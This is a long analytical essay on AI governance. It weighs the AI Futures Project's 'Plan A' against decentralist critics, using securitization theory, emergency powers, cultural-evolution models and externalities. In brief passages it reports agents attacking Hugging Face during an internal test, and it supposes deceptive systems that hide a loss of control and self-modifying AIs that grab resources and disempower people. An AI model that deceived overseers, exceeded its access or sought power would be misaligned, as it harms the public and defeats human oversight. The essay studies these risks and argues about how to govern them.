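None of these measures shows how much harm a system can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said it was unclear how rising capability translated into real-world impact, since models that could finish hard programming tasks could not reliably work as remote assistants. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough for a company to replace its programmers with AI.

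Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the latest doublings, because the best models had passed 30 minutes well before 2026.

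Models' judgement is also improving less than their programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. If danger depends on choosing good research directions or running an organisation, the danger may grow more slowly than the time horizon.

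Decentralists add that society adopts new technology slowly. Krier objects that Plan A's economic model moves too quickly from AI systems that can do a task to machines that are reliable, legal to use and integrated into organisations. Each of those steps takes time, which gives people a chance to learn. A hospital that spends three years fitting an AI system into its work may find the faults before other hospitals copy it. For harms from widespread use, such as job losses or bad medical advice, the relevant doubling time is that of adoption. If adoption doubles every two years, a two-year cycle falls only one doubling behind.

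This answer is good for those harms but weaker for loss of control. Kokotajlo complained to 80,000 Hours that AI companies are automating their own jobs first. A laboratory can use a new model for research without winning customers, and adoption there is fast. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. A company could therefore build something dangerous while most offices and hospitals still worked as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so slow adoption elsewhere did not protect anyone.

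### Whether institutions can speed up too

Institutions can use AI too. Investigators could search thousands of incident reports in an afternoon, and automated researchers have already shown they can mitigate known failures. If AI cut a two-year cycle to one year, new rules would lag by a factor of 8 instead of 64.

The slowest stages would limit how much time AI saves. Suppose half of a two-year cycle is analysis, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is consultation, debate and voting, which stay as slow as before. The cycle would still take about 13 months, during which a capability that doubles every four months grows roughly tenfold. Kokotajlo accepts that people who think at ordinary human speed hold back social change, though he expects AI assistants to speed them up. Governments could use emergency powers to skip some stages, but those powers carry their own risks.

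Plan A depends on similar help from AI forecasters, which Alexander describes as advising voters and politicians and so creating the political will for its reforms. Anyone who counts on this effect can't also assume that institutions without a plan would stay as slow as they are now.

The reply is also stronger against legislatures than against discovery processes in general. Hayek's tin users adjusted without waiting for a law, and an AI company can change a faulty model in days. Treaties usually take longer. If governments are too slow to regulate AI, planners have to explain how the same governments could negotiate Plan A quickly enough.

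Their best answer is that a single early agreement would slow everything that follows. If the deal stretched the doubling time from four months to two years, institutions working in ordinary two-year cycles would fall only one doubling behind. Governments would have to act quickly once, to reach the agreement, and could then learn at their usual pace.

### The speeds at which the reply works

The reply succeeds only if the dangerous capability grows several-fold within one correction cycle, before wide use has exposed the danger, and AI does not speed up correction to match. These conditions do not require superintelligence in 2027. A capability that doubled every eight months would still grow eightfold during a two-year correction cycle.

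If progress is much slower than that, the case for Plan A largely disappears. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence is probably near, accepts that anyone who doesn't think so should oppose Plan A and everything like it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about forecasts. As Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has observed, the two camps assume different futures.

Very fast progress is a problem for planners too. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, and Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to prepare. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the plan's designers now expect, the deal and the technology would both come too late. The designers therefore now call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In *Quickly, There's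 No Time*, Zvi quotes this advice and also warns against a plan that fails if the crucial events come later than 2027.

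## Claims of emergency and the dangers of acting on them

An argument that institutions are too slow is also an argument for bypassing them. Decentralists distrust such arguments because leaders who want more power have often said there was no time for debate, and the public could seldom check whether they were right until later. Courts, hearings and a hostile press slow a government down, but they also expose its mistakes. A government that rushes a plan loses some of this correction when it knows least about the plan's faults.

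### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the process in *Security* (1998). They called it securitization: presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. It has three steps:

1. A speaker names something that must survive, such as a nation, and a threat that will destroy it unless people act at once.
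2. An audience accepts the claim.
3. Leaders can then justify extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, censorship or rule by decree.

A speaker whom nobody believes has only attempted securitization. The attempt succeeds once enough people would accept extraordinary measures, even if leaders never use them. Some subjects, such as dikes in the Netherlands, one of the book's examples, need hardly any argument because earlier generations already agreed that they were urgent.

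The theory allows for real threats, such as the sea that the dikes keep out. Buzan and his colleagues studied what happens when people agree to treat something as a threat, and left the question of whether it is one to others. They did think societies should generally prefer ordinary politics, where opponents can object and bargain.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* warns that the present race "could easily get us all killed". Many of the people making these claims build AI or used to, which gives them authority but also makes their claims hard for outsiders to check.

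People disagree about whether to believe the advocates. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, found Plan A so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. The plan's designers expect most people to agree with them by the 2028 presidential election.

The US government has already taken some unusual measures. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) recounts that it temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Alexander describes the rules for such models as informal, with companies "voluntarily" delaying a release until they can satisfy the government.

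The effect of an emergency claim depends greatly on what the speaker says must survive. Nathan Sears asked in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), why states so often fail to treat threats to all of humanity as emergencies. One of his cases was the attempt after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because the great powers treated the bomb as a matter of national security. Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) found that Beijing had used the language of national security to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind AI. If this pattern holds, people may accept that AI is a matter of survival and conclude that their own country must build it first.

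People already use the race with China to argue against safeguards. Zvi complains that people dismiss almost any safety measure on the ground that America would "Lose To China", and Astral Codex Ten imagines a politician who wants to gut safety regulation for the same reason. Anyone who distrusts planners' claims of urgency should therefore also distrust such claims from those racing to build AI. A company that says it can't stop for safety tests because of China is also asking the public to give up a safeguard because time is short. But it isn't asking for the power to inspect everyone else's data centres, so worries about state power apply mainly to the planners.

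### What governments do with emergency powers

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), Hayek wrote that emergencies have always been "the pretext on which the safeguards of individual liberty have been eroded". He added that whoever holds emergency powers can easily make sure the emergency continues. He offered this as a general observation, without case studies. He still accepted that a free society might need such powers during an invasion, a rebellion or a natural disaster. His remedy was to separate those who declare an emergency from those who gain power from it. One assembly would make the declaration, give up its own powers to another body, and keep only the right to revoke them.

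In his history *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in which government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Laws and court rulings from the crisis remain available, and people get used to them. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to restrict dealings with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, when the country was at peace, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks.

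Higgs also found a crisis that did not produce a ratchet. During the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland and much of the American elite opposed a larger role for government, and its role stayed small. The ratchet therefore depends partly on what people believe. The effect is also hard to prove, because nobody can observe a United States that avoided the crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest welfare states, so a government can grow without fighting a war.

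In a 2021 article for BBC Future, Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes at the University of Cambridge, used the term "stomp reflex" for governments' tendency to abuse emergency powers in a crisis. Kemp takes the risk of human extinction seriously, so his warning does not stem from complacency.

The best statistical evidence of these dangers comes from Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who compared national constitutions in *Emergencies* (2022). They found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The correlation doesn't prove this, because badly governed countries may be more likely to write such constitutions. But it counts against the assumption that a government with more emergency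 powers will save more lives.

### The charge against Plan A

Krier accuses the planners of false urgency. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his complaint that their ideas about sudden, self-improving AI "legitimise a state of emergency", and that their scenario ignores how people would adapt outside "a comprehensive emergency regime". He argues that past horrors depended more often on the machinery of the state than on commerce, and that taps on data centre networks and the ability to shut down 90 percent of training compute would give governments new tools for repression. The plan's inspections would catch a country that cheated on the deal, but he sees little in them to stop a government that abused it.

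Krier also sees risks in a weak state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argued in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that artificial general intelligence could push free societies towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state with unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private actors with powerful AI. They concluded that avoiding both would take deliberate institutional innovation.

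Naam thinks Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. When another reader pointed to the plan's many protections, Naam agreed that its intent was anti-authoritarian but said "its actual proposals are profoundly authoritarian". He considered this mismatch between intent and proposals common in the twentieth century. If he is right, Plan A would meet one of Scott's conditions for a planned disaster. Naam does support some oversight, including third-party audits.

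*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* makes the most concrete version of the charge. It argues that optical taps would let governments read in plain text what passes through AI systems. Since the plan's designers expect almost the whole economy to run on AI, governments could watch people do business, design products or plan an election campaign.

Plan A does reserve some computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests. According to this critique, the plan caps computing with a firm guarantee of such privacy at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. The cap is 100 million for computing with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and 100 billion for computing with no guarantee. The firmly protected part would be about one-millionth of the total. The critic expects governments to drop even this protection, since the rest of the deal would work without it.

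### The planners' replies

The AI Futures Project answers that the government already has most of these powers. The president can commandeer an AI company under the Defense Production Act, destroy its revenue with export controls, and find out what happens in its data centres. Alexander adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how well those customers protect the chips. He follows the subject but does not remember hearing about the rules at the time.

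The Defense Production Act is an awkward example for planners. Congress passed it in 1950, the first year of the Korean War, and has renewed it many times, much as Higgs would have predicted. Holding a power in reserve is also different from using it every day. As one reader of the reply to Krier observed, a president who seized a company would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. Routine inspections don't have these drawbacks. In the same discussion, a member of the Plan A team conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

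Alexander also denies that Plan A's rules for chips are extraordinary. American factories that make the anti-anxiety drug Xanax have to register and accept inspections, as do the pharmacies that buy it, yet a month's supply costs $14 and most people are unaffected. He estimates that the plan would move chipmaking from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. His comparison fits chip registration better than the taps, which could reveal what people ask AI systems and what the systems do for them. Alexander himself recalls that the cocaine ban led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches, so much of a rule's harm can come from its enforcement.

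The planners' more distinctive reply is that transparency spreads power. If companies had to publish their research, the public and foreign governments could see what only insiders and the US government can see now, and rivals could catch up. The team predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. On the team's forecast, leaving AI alone could also lead to dictatorship, because without a deal a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences, if anyone controlled them at all.

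The weakness of this reply is that a government could adopt the controls and leave out the protections. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and never make companies publish their research. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argued more generally that whoever carries out a plan that spreads power would gain by switching to a similar plan that doesn't.

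A member of the AI Futures Project accepted in that discussion that the United States and China might switch to a more authoritarian version of Plan A, but argued that every other plan has the same problem and that only a full halt could seriously claim to carry less risk of surveillance. The member also said Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with far more private computing. If so, the designers could answer part of the objection by making both changes.

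### Covid and plans made in advance

Planners also argue that governments will take drastic action in a crisis whether or not anyone has prepared for it. Zvi gives the example of Covid. In January 2020, few people expected democratic governments to close most businesses, keep people at home and hand out trillions of dollars. Governments did all of this within months, in response to a disease that killed at most a few percent of those who caught it. Zvi argues that people who lack good tools will use bad ones, and he thinks more and better planning that January and February would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have called the proposals authoritarian.

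Alexander supports the same conclusion by citing the economist Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman wrote of a crisis "actual or perceived". Having a plan ready makes it easier to act on a false alarm as well as a real one.

Covid shows that governments improvise, but it is weaker evidence that plans help. Britain's pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, was for influenza, and the public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

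The aftermath also varied. Most democracies ended their lockdowns. In Hungary, parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree from March 2020 with no fixed time limit. The government gave up those powers in June, took new ones in November, and in 2022 cited the war in Ukraine instead of the pandemic as its justification. A plan made in advance is therefore more useful if it also specifies how emergency powers will end.

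### Whether calling it an emergency helps

Much of this exchange conflates whether superintelligence threatens human survival with whether calling it an emergency would improve the response. Zvi observes that people who equate controls on computing with dictatorship mostly don't expect superintelligence soon, and he treats this as the real disagreement. Naam partly supports this view, saying he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI systems plausibly inclined to do harm.

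But someone can be certain of a threat and still doubt the proposed response. The disasters that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied were real, and greater emergency powers were still associated with more deaths. Emergency language is most useful when people know what to do but lack the motivation to do it. When nobody is sure what will work, it can do harm by making objections look like obstruction. Preparing to track chips is closer to the first situation, and safety research on superintelligence is closer to the second.

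Alexander's timetable partly reflects this difference. He wants low-risk, reversible steps now and expects the strong measures only when an intelligence explosion is clearly approaching. Waiting for visible danger makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time for debate if the danger is real.

Vitalik Buterin proposes settling in advance what would count as an emergency, which would stop anyone from creating one just by announcing it. AI sceptics and people worried about AI would agree on a list of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of them occurred within a set period, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Each side could accept this because it expects its own prediction about the triggers to come true. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have crossed earlier red lines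 with almost no hesitation. The triggers would also have to detect a loss of control early, when a deceptive system might show no visible signs of it.

### Safeguards

Plan A has partial versions of the usual protections against abuse of emergency powers.

| Safeguard | Abuse it guards against | What Plan A offers |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | An emergency that never ends | A slowdown of about a decade, which governments may extend |
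| Courts | Officials who exceed their powers | A tentative suggestion that courts serve as a "backstop" |
| Independent review | False claims about the danger | Published research, and inspectors from a rival country |
| A separate body to declare the emergency | Leaders who declare one to empower themselves | A role for Congress, though heads of government settle the hardest disputes |
| Privacy rules | Surveillance of ordinary users | No record of requests on a small share of computing power |

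Independent review is the plan's best safeguard. If regulators banned a training method, anyone could inspect the evidence and dispute it. The AI Futures Project points out that the executive branch can currently restrict a model without showing the public how it decided or whether the model was more dangerous than its competitors. In the scenario, regulators in both countries make their evidence public, but Krier finds it hard to believe that China would do so.

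Time limits work only if renewal is difficult. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. Plan A's slowdown ends when people judge that it is safe to go on. If the governments running the controls make that judgement, they also decide how long they keep their powers, which is what Hayek worried about.

Krier mocks the suggestion about courts as a reinvention of judicial review. American judges could hear challenges to the plan anyway. Friedman, the critic of Plan A's politics, implies this when he lists the courts among the bodies that could obstruct it. Judges could do less about bargains between governments. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree in 2031 about a method that lets AI systems keep learning after release, and the American president and Xi Jinping settle the dispute by bargaining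 and threatening each other.

Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as keeping the whole transition reversible, but that description does not easily fit its last stage as Astral Codex Ten presents it. Around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use them to seize power, while people still run ordinary policy. If the AI systems are as trustworthy as the plan requires, this could prevent abuses that no court could stop. But people could then take back the powers they had handed over only if the AI systems let them, whereas Hayek's assembly could always reclaim those it had lent.

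## Whether inherited institutions can handle threats without precedent

The planners' third reply to the knowledge objection is that institutions developed in response to old threats may fail against a new one. Courts and elected assemblies can restrain a government during an emergency because people developed them over centuries of dealing with rulers who abused their powers, but none of that experience involved superintelligence. This reply challenges a belief many decentralists share with Hayek, that inherited institutions contain more knowledge than the people who run them.

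### How a practice can contain more than its users know

In his later work, Hayek explained this hidden knowledge by a kind of evolution. Groups followed different rules, the groups with better rules prospered, and others copied them or died out. A rule could spread this way even if nobody knew why it worked. The process needs variation (people do things differently), selective copying (they imitate some people more than others) and retention (they keep what they have copied and pass it on).

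The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave a well-known example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Manioc, or cassava, is a filling root whose bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people slowly. *Tradition Is Smarter Than You Are*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes his account of the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who scrape, grate and wash the roots over several days to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. An extract in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* adds that Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

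Most of the traditional processing of bitter manioc looks unnecessary. Boiling alone removes much of the bitterness and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, so a woman who stopped there would save hours and notice nothing wrong. Swollen necks or nerve damage might appear years later, when she would have little reason to blame the manioc. Henrich reports no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning among the peoples of the Americas who have long relied on the plant. African farmers received it from the Portuguese without the processing methods, and poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

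Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, challenge the idea that people copy such practices blindly. Tukanoan women do have reasons of their own. Dufour (2017), in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*, suggests that they may favour toxic varieties for their higher yields, and found that they chose a variety mainly for the food they meant to make from it. Amazonian peoples may also have evolved a better tolerance for cyanide. So the women know more than Henrich's version suggests, and the processing may be less vital. But people can have good reasons for a practice and still not know everything it does for them.

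Copying doesn't have to be exact for this to work. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, explain a model from *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which each learner adopts the average of two other people's versions of a practice. Averaging halves the variation *V* in every generation, while mistakes in learning, with variance *ε*, put some back:

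*V*′ = ½(*V* + *ε*)

The variation settles at *V* = *ε*. Mistakes keep everyone from ending up doing the same thing, which would leave nothing to select. People who imitate their more successful neighbours can therefore gradually improve a practice that none of them fully understands.

### What the process needs

For this to happen there must be many separate trials and survivors whom others can copy. People must also be able to see who is doing well, even if they can't tell why. And the environment has to stay much the same between the trial and the copying. (Lindblom's critic Yehezkel Dror set a similar condition for muddling through.)

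One person's experience is often a poor guide. The Stanford course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* give the example of William Wills, who tried to cross Australia in 1860–61 and came to depend on nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal Australians knew how to prepare. If nardoo is prepared wrongly, it destroys vitamin B1. In his last journal entry, Wills wrote that he was too weak to move, but that as far as his appetite was concerned, nardoo "gives me the greatest satisfaction". He seems to have died of the resulting deficiency.

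Long experience can also be the wrong kind. In *Culture*, Boyd describes the expedition of Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller who set out in 1845 with a large, well-equipped crew. Ice trapped them for two winters and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised their children for centuries. Planners fear that today's institutions also have the wrong kind of experience for dealing with superintelligence. Franklin's men could at least have copied the Inuit, but today's institutions have no one to copy, because no society has lived with superintelligence.

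### A model of copying in a changing world

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out how much the speed of change matters. He imagined a species whose members either find out for themselves what works, at some loss to themselves, or copy someone from the previous generation.

A simplified version runs as follows. A share *q* of each generation learn for themselves and always get it right. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation. Between one generation and the next, the environment changes with probability *u*, and every old practice becomes wrong. Let *x* be the long-run chance that a copier is right. The person they copied was right either because that person had learned independently, which has probability *q*, or because that person had copied successfully, which has probability (1 − *q*)*x*. The practice still works only if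 nothing has changed since, so:

*x* = (1 − *u*)[*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*]

Solving for *x* gives:

*x* = (1 − *u*)*q* / [1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)]

| Share who learn for themselves | Copiers right if *u* = 0.05 | Copiers right if *u* = 0.2 | Copiers right if *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 44% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 94% | 76% | 44% |

More independent learners improve a copier's chance of learning the right behavior, but they can't raise it above 1 − *u*, where *u* is the probability that the environment changes in a given generation. If the environment changes in half of all generations, tradition is wrong at least half the time, however carefully the previous generation explored.

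The same formula appears in Rogers, where it gives the chance that copied information is up to date. His environment has only two states, and a disturbance is equally likely to leave it in either, so an outdated practice is still right half the time. With 20 percent independent learners, copiers would be right about 90 percent of the time at *u* = 0.05 and 58 percent at *u* = 0.5, instead of 79 and 17 percent. Later work, such as *The importance of life history and population regulation* (Deffner and McElreath, 2020), makes the harsher assumption that a change makes every existing practice wrong. Institutions probably fall between these two assumptions, since a new technology rarely makes a court or a parliament useless overnight.

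Even in the milder version, where 90 percent of a population copy and 95 percent are to behave appropriately, Rogers' equations require an average of 162 generations between changes. He put that at nearly 4,700 years for humans.

The model is too simple to show that people should abandon tradition, as Rogers himself warned. It leaves out four things that make real cultures more adaptable:

- Learners may prefer to copy successful people.
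- They may be inclined to pick up useful behaviour more readily than harmful behaviour.
- They can improve what they copy, so that knowledge accumulates.
- They can choose between copying and exploring according to how good their information is.

Rogers also assumed that a practice works equally well no matter how many people follow it. That may be true of a farming technique but is seldom true of a law, so he thought the model was probably a poor guide to social behaviour, which is what institutions consist of.

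Later researchers added some of the missing abilities. *Does Culture Evolve?* describes a 2007 model by Magnus Enquist and colleagues in which learners copy first, then explore for themselves if the result is unsatisfactory, and do better than a population without culture. If everyone in the simplified model did this and could always recognise a failure, everyone would end up right even at *u* = 0.5, and only every second generation, on average, would have to start again.

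People can also copy their contemporaries. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* cites Margaret Mead's suggestion that young people follow their elders when society changes slowly, and notes that they have turned to their peers since the 1960s. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* found in a simulation that copying peers could be useful even when conditions changed quickly, provided that individuals also learned from their own results. Similarly, a government could copy another country's recent AI rules instead of relying on its own much older ones.

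With these additions, culture does better than the worst figures in the table, but only if people can see their failures and survive them. Wills, for example, would have passed Enquist's test for satisfaction until he could no longer walk.

### What survival so far can show

Planners apply this theory to AI. Societies have tried out courts, parliaments and markets many times, and bad versions have often failed where other societies could see it, but none of these trials included a transition to superintelligence. There is also only one global civilization to try it on, so if the transition fails everywhere, no better-adapted society will be left to copy.

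The survival of inherited institutions so far is weak evidence that they could handle superintelligence. Suppose one person believes they can, while another believes they can handle wars, recessions and epidemics but not superintelligence. Both people would expect the institutions to have lasted until today, so the institutions' survival is no reason to favour either view.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a specific reason to expect failure. People influence institutions openly through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, but institutions have also served people because they could not run without them. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so businesses have had to please people who earn most of their money by working. Governments have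 needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

If AI did the work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less need to keep its citizens content. This could happen without a machine seizing power or any change to the constitution. Kulveit and colleagues write that the importance of the state's dependence on its citizens is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence".

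Advocates of planned transitions see the same safeguard in culture, where an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread and maintain such an ideology, it could survive despite the harm it did to people.

History offers some partial precedents. *Does Culture Evolve?* mentions the Yir Yoront of northern Australia, whose social order depended largely on making and controlling stone axes. Older men owned the axes, and others had to borrow them. Missionaries then gave out steel axes, hoping to make people more productive. The new axes cut well, but people no longer needed the older men, and the social consequences were devastating.

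Oil states are a larger example, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Many give their citizens little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. Representative institutions can apparently survive the loss of one reason for having them, at least where they were already strong. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and engineers, so its history doesn't show what would happen if AI could do all those jobs.

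In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that this kind of scenario leaves out the people who would resist. He objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as though society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to organise against AI and others to organise against those opponents. The mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

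This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as automatic. But Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice and stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Unions would also lose leverage, since a strike works only if employers need the strikers. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers still need workers, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see.

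Robin Hanson doubts inherited culture for a reason that does not depend on AI. In his work on cultural drift, which he began publishing in 2024, he argues that humanity once consisted of many small, poor cultures, and that famine, disease and war soon eliminated harmful customs. Today there are fewer cultures, and they are rich and peaceful enough to live with their mistakes for a long time. Their values also change faster. Hanson concludes that cultures can now drift into harmful habits without anything to correct them, and gives falling birth rates as his main example.

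If he is right, some modern institutions owe more to fashion than to selection, and their age is weaker evidence for them than people claim. His example is disputable, because people may have fewer children simply because they want to and can, and governments may yet adapt. Either way, the theory gives little support to planners, since a single worldwide AI regime would leave even fewer separate experiments.

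### General methods for new problems

Decentralists reply that planners have misdescribed what societies inherit. A recipe for manioc solves one problem, but courts, laboratories and markets are general methods for dealing with problems nobody has seen before. In 1916, for example, the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether Buick owed anything to a driver who was injured when a wheel collapsed, even though the company had never dealt with him. The judges had few cases about cars, so they reasoned from older cases, including one from 1852 about a mislabelled bottle of poison, and held Buick responsible.

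Culture may have developed in response to change. Richerson and Boyd argue in *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* that its basic function was to help people cope with a varying environment as the climate deteriorated. This fits the models, in which copying helps when conditions change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for the last generation's knowledge to be useful.

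An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats bureaucracies, democracy and large language models as social technologies that, like Hayek's prices, condense a complicated world into something people can act on. It argues that the real Singularity, the moment of transformation that science fiction places in the future, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is its latest stage. Societies have absorbed enormous novelties before, though the essay grants that the institutions that did so could seem monstrous to the people they harmed.

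This record is better evidence than survival alone. Suppose that institutions good at handling new problems in general have a 95 percent chance of getting through each major one, while institutions suited only to familiar problems have an 80 percent chance. After ten successes, someone who began with even odds should be about 85 percent confident that their institutions are good at handling new problems.

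But that confidence applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence resembles the earlier ten. The Buick case reached court because an injured man lived to sue and the company remained subject to the law. People also had a long time to fix the problems industrialisation caused. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Parliament did not create a proper factory inspectorate until 1833. If AI also took away people's economic leverage, they would lose one of the ways workers made governments and employers listen.

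Planners have no precedent for such threats either, as a discussion of the essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* illustrates. The essay argues that even if the first powerful AI systems were fairly kind and progress were smooth, competition among systems that can copy and modify themselves would eventually favour those that grab the most resources. It concludes that muddling through is unsafe unless someone builds lasting safeguards early.

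One commenter asked how someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have made sure that everything went well. That person might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. The commenter thought that any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and that drastic steps towards it would probably have made things worse. The essayist conceded most of this, adding that the inventor of the cotton gin had meant to make slavery less harsh but had helped to expand it. The essayist maintained only that a little foresight is possible, since anyone who saw the first steam train and expected life to go on as before was badly wrong, and admitted to knowing no way to reach lasting safeguards without some muddling through.

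Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their argument damages confidence in inherited institutions more than any other, but they do not claim to have a replacement.

Plan A is partly tested, because it borrows from familiar practices such as arms inspections and the registration of dangerous goods, but the combination has been tried only in its designers' role-playing exercises. If practices gain their hidden knowledge through selection, the plan has been through almost no selection that could supply it. Someone who trusted courts and legislatures to manage superintelligence because they managed railways and factories should trust them less after hearing the planners' reply, but has no reason yet to trust Plan A more.

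## Failures of incentive rather than of knowledge

A developer can know that an AI system is dangerous and build it anyway, because the developer would get most of the gains and other people would bear most of the losses. Planners who emphasize this think the knowledge objection misdiagnoses the problem. More trials would show companies how large the risk is, but they might still take it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that trial and error happens today, but expects companies to choose what the market wants over what is safer.

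Hayek accepted the economic principle behind this reply. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that competition and private property work well only if an owner gains from every useful service the property provides and "suffers for all the damages caused to others by its use". Factory smoke, deforestation and some methods of farming break this condition. Economists call such damage an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying it.

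Externalities also distort the information in prices. If a tin smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, tin is too cheap, and manufacturers far away use more of it than they should. They respond to the price just as Hayek described, but the price leaves out the damage to the river.

Hayek thought the need for direct regulation in such cases was no reason to suppress competition where it could work. He allowed rules about methods of production, such as a ban on a poisonous substance, if they applied equally to all producers and did more good than harm. But he opposed controls on prices and quantities, because prices would then stop reflecting changes in people's circumstances. By this standard, a ban on a dangerous way of training AI is easier to defend than Plan A's limits on computing power.

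### A firm with perfect knowledge

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm worth $1 trillion would gain $100 billion by being the first to build a powerful AI system. Hurrying to be first adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1,000 trillion, more than eight years of global output.

| | The firm | The world |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being first | $100 billion | $100 billion |
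| Largest possible loss | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 10% | 0.01% |

The firm can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to gain $90 billion and goes ahead. At any risk between 0.01 and 10 percent, the firm benefits from hurrying even though it is bad for the world.

An incentive problem can also cause a knowledge problem. A firm that would go ahead whether the true risk was 0.1 percent or 5 percent has little reason to do research that could tell the two apart, because the result would not change its decision.

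The example leaves out benefits to the public, which the firm doesn't fully collect either. If the system brought cures worth $20 trillion that nobody would otherwise get, a 1 percent risk would be worth taking. But if a more careful rival would have released a similar system a year later, hurrying gives the public only one extra year of those benefits.

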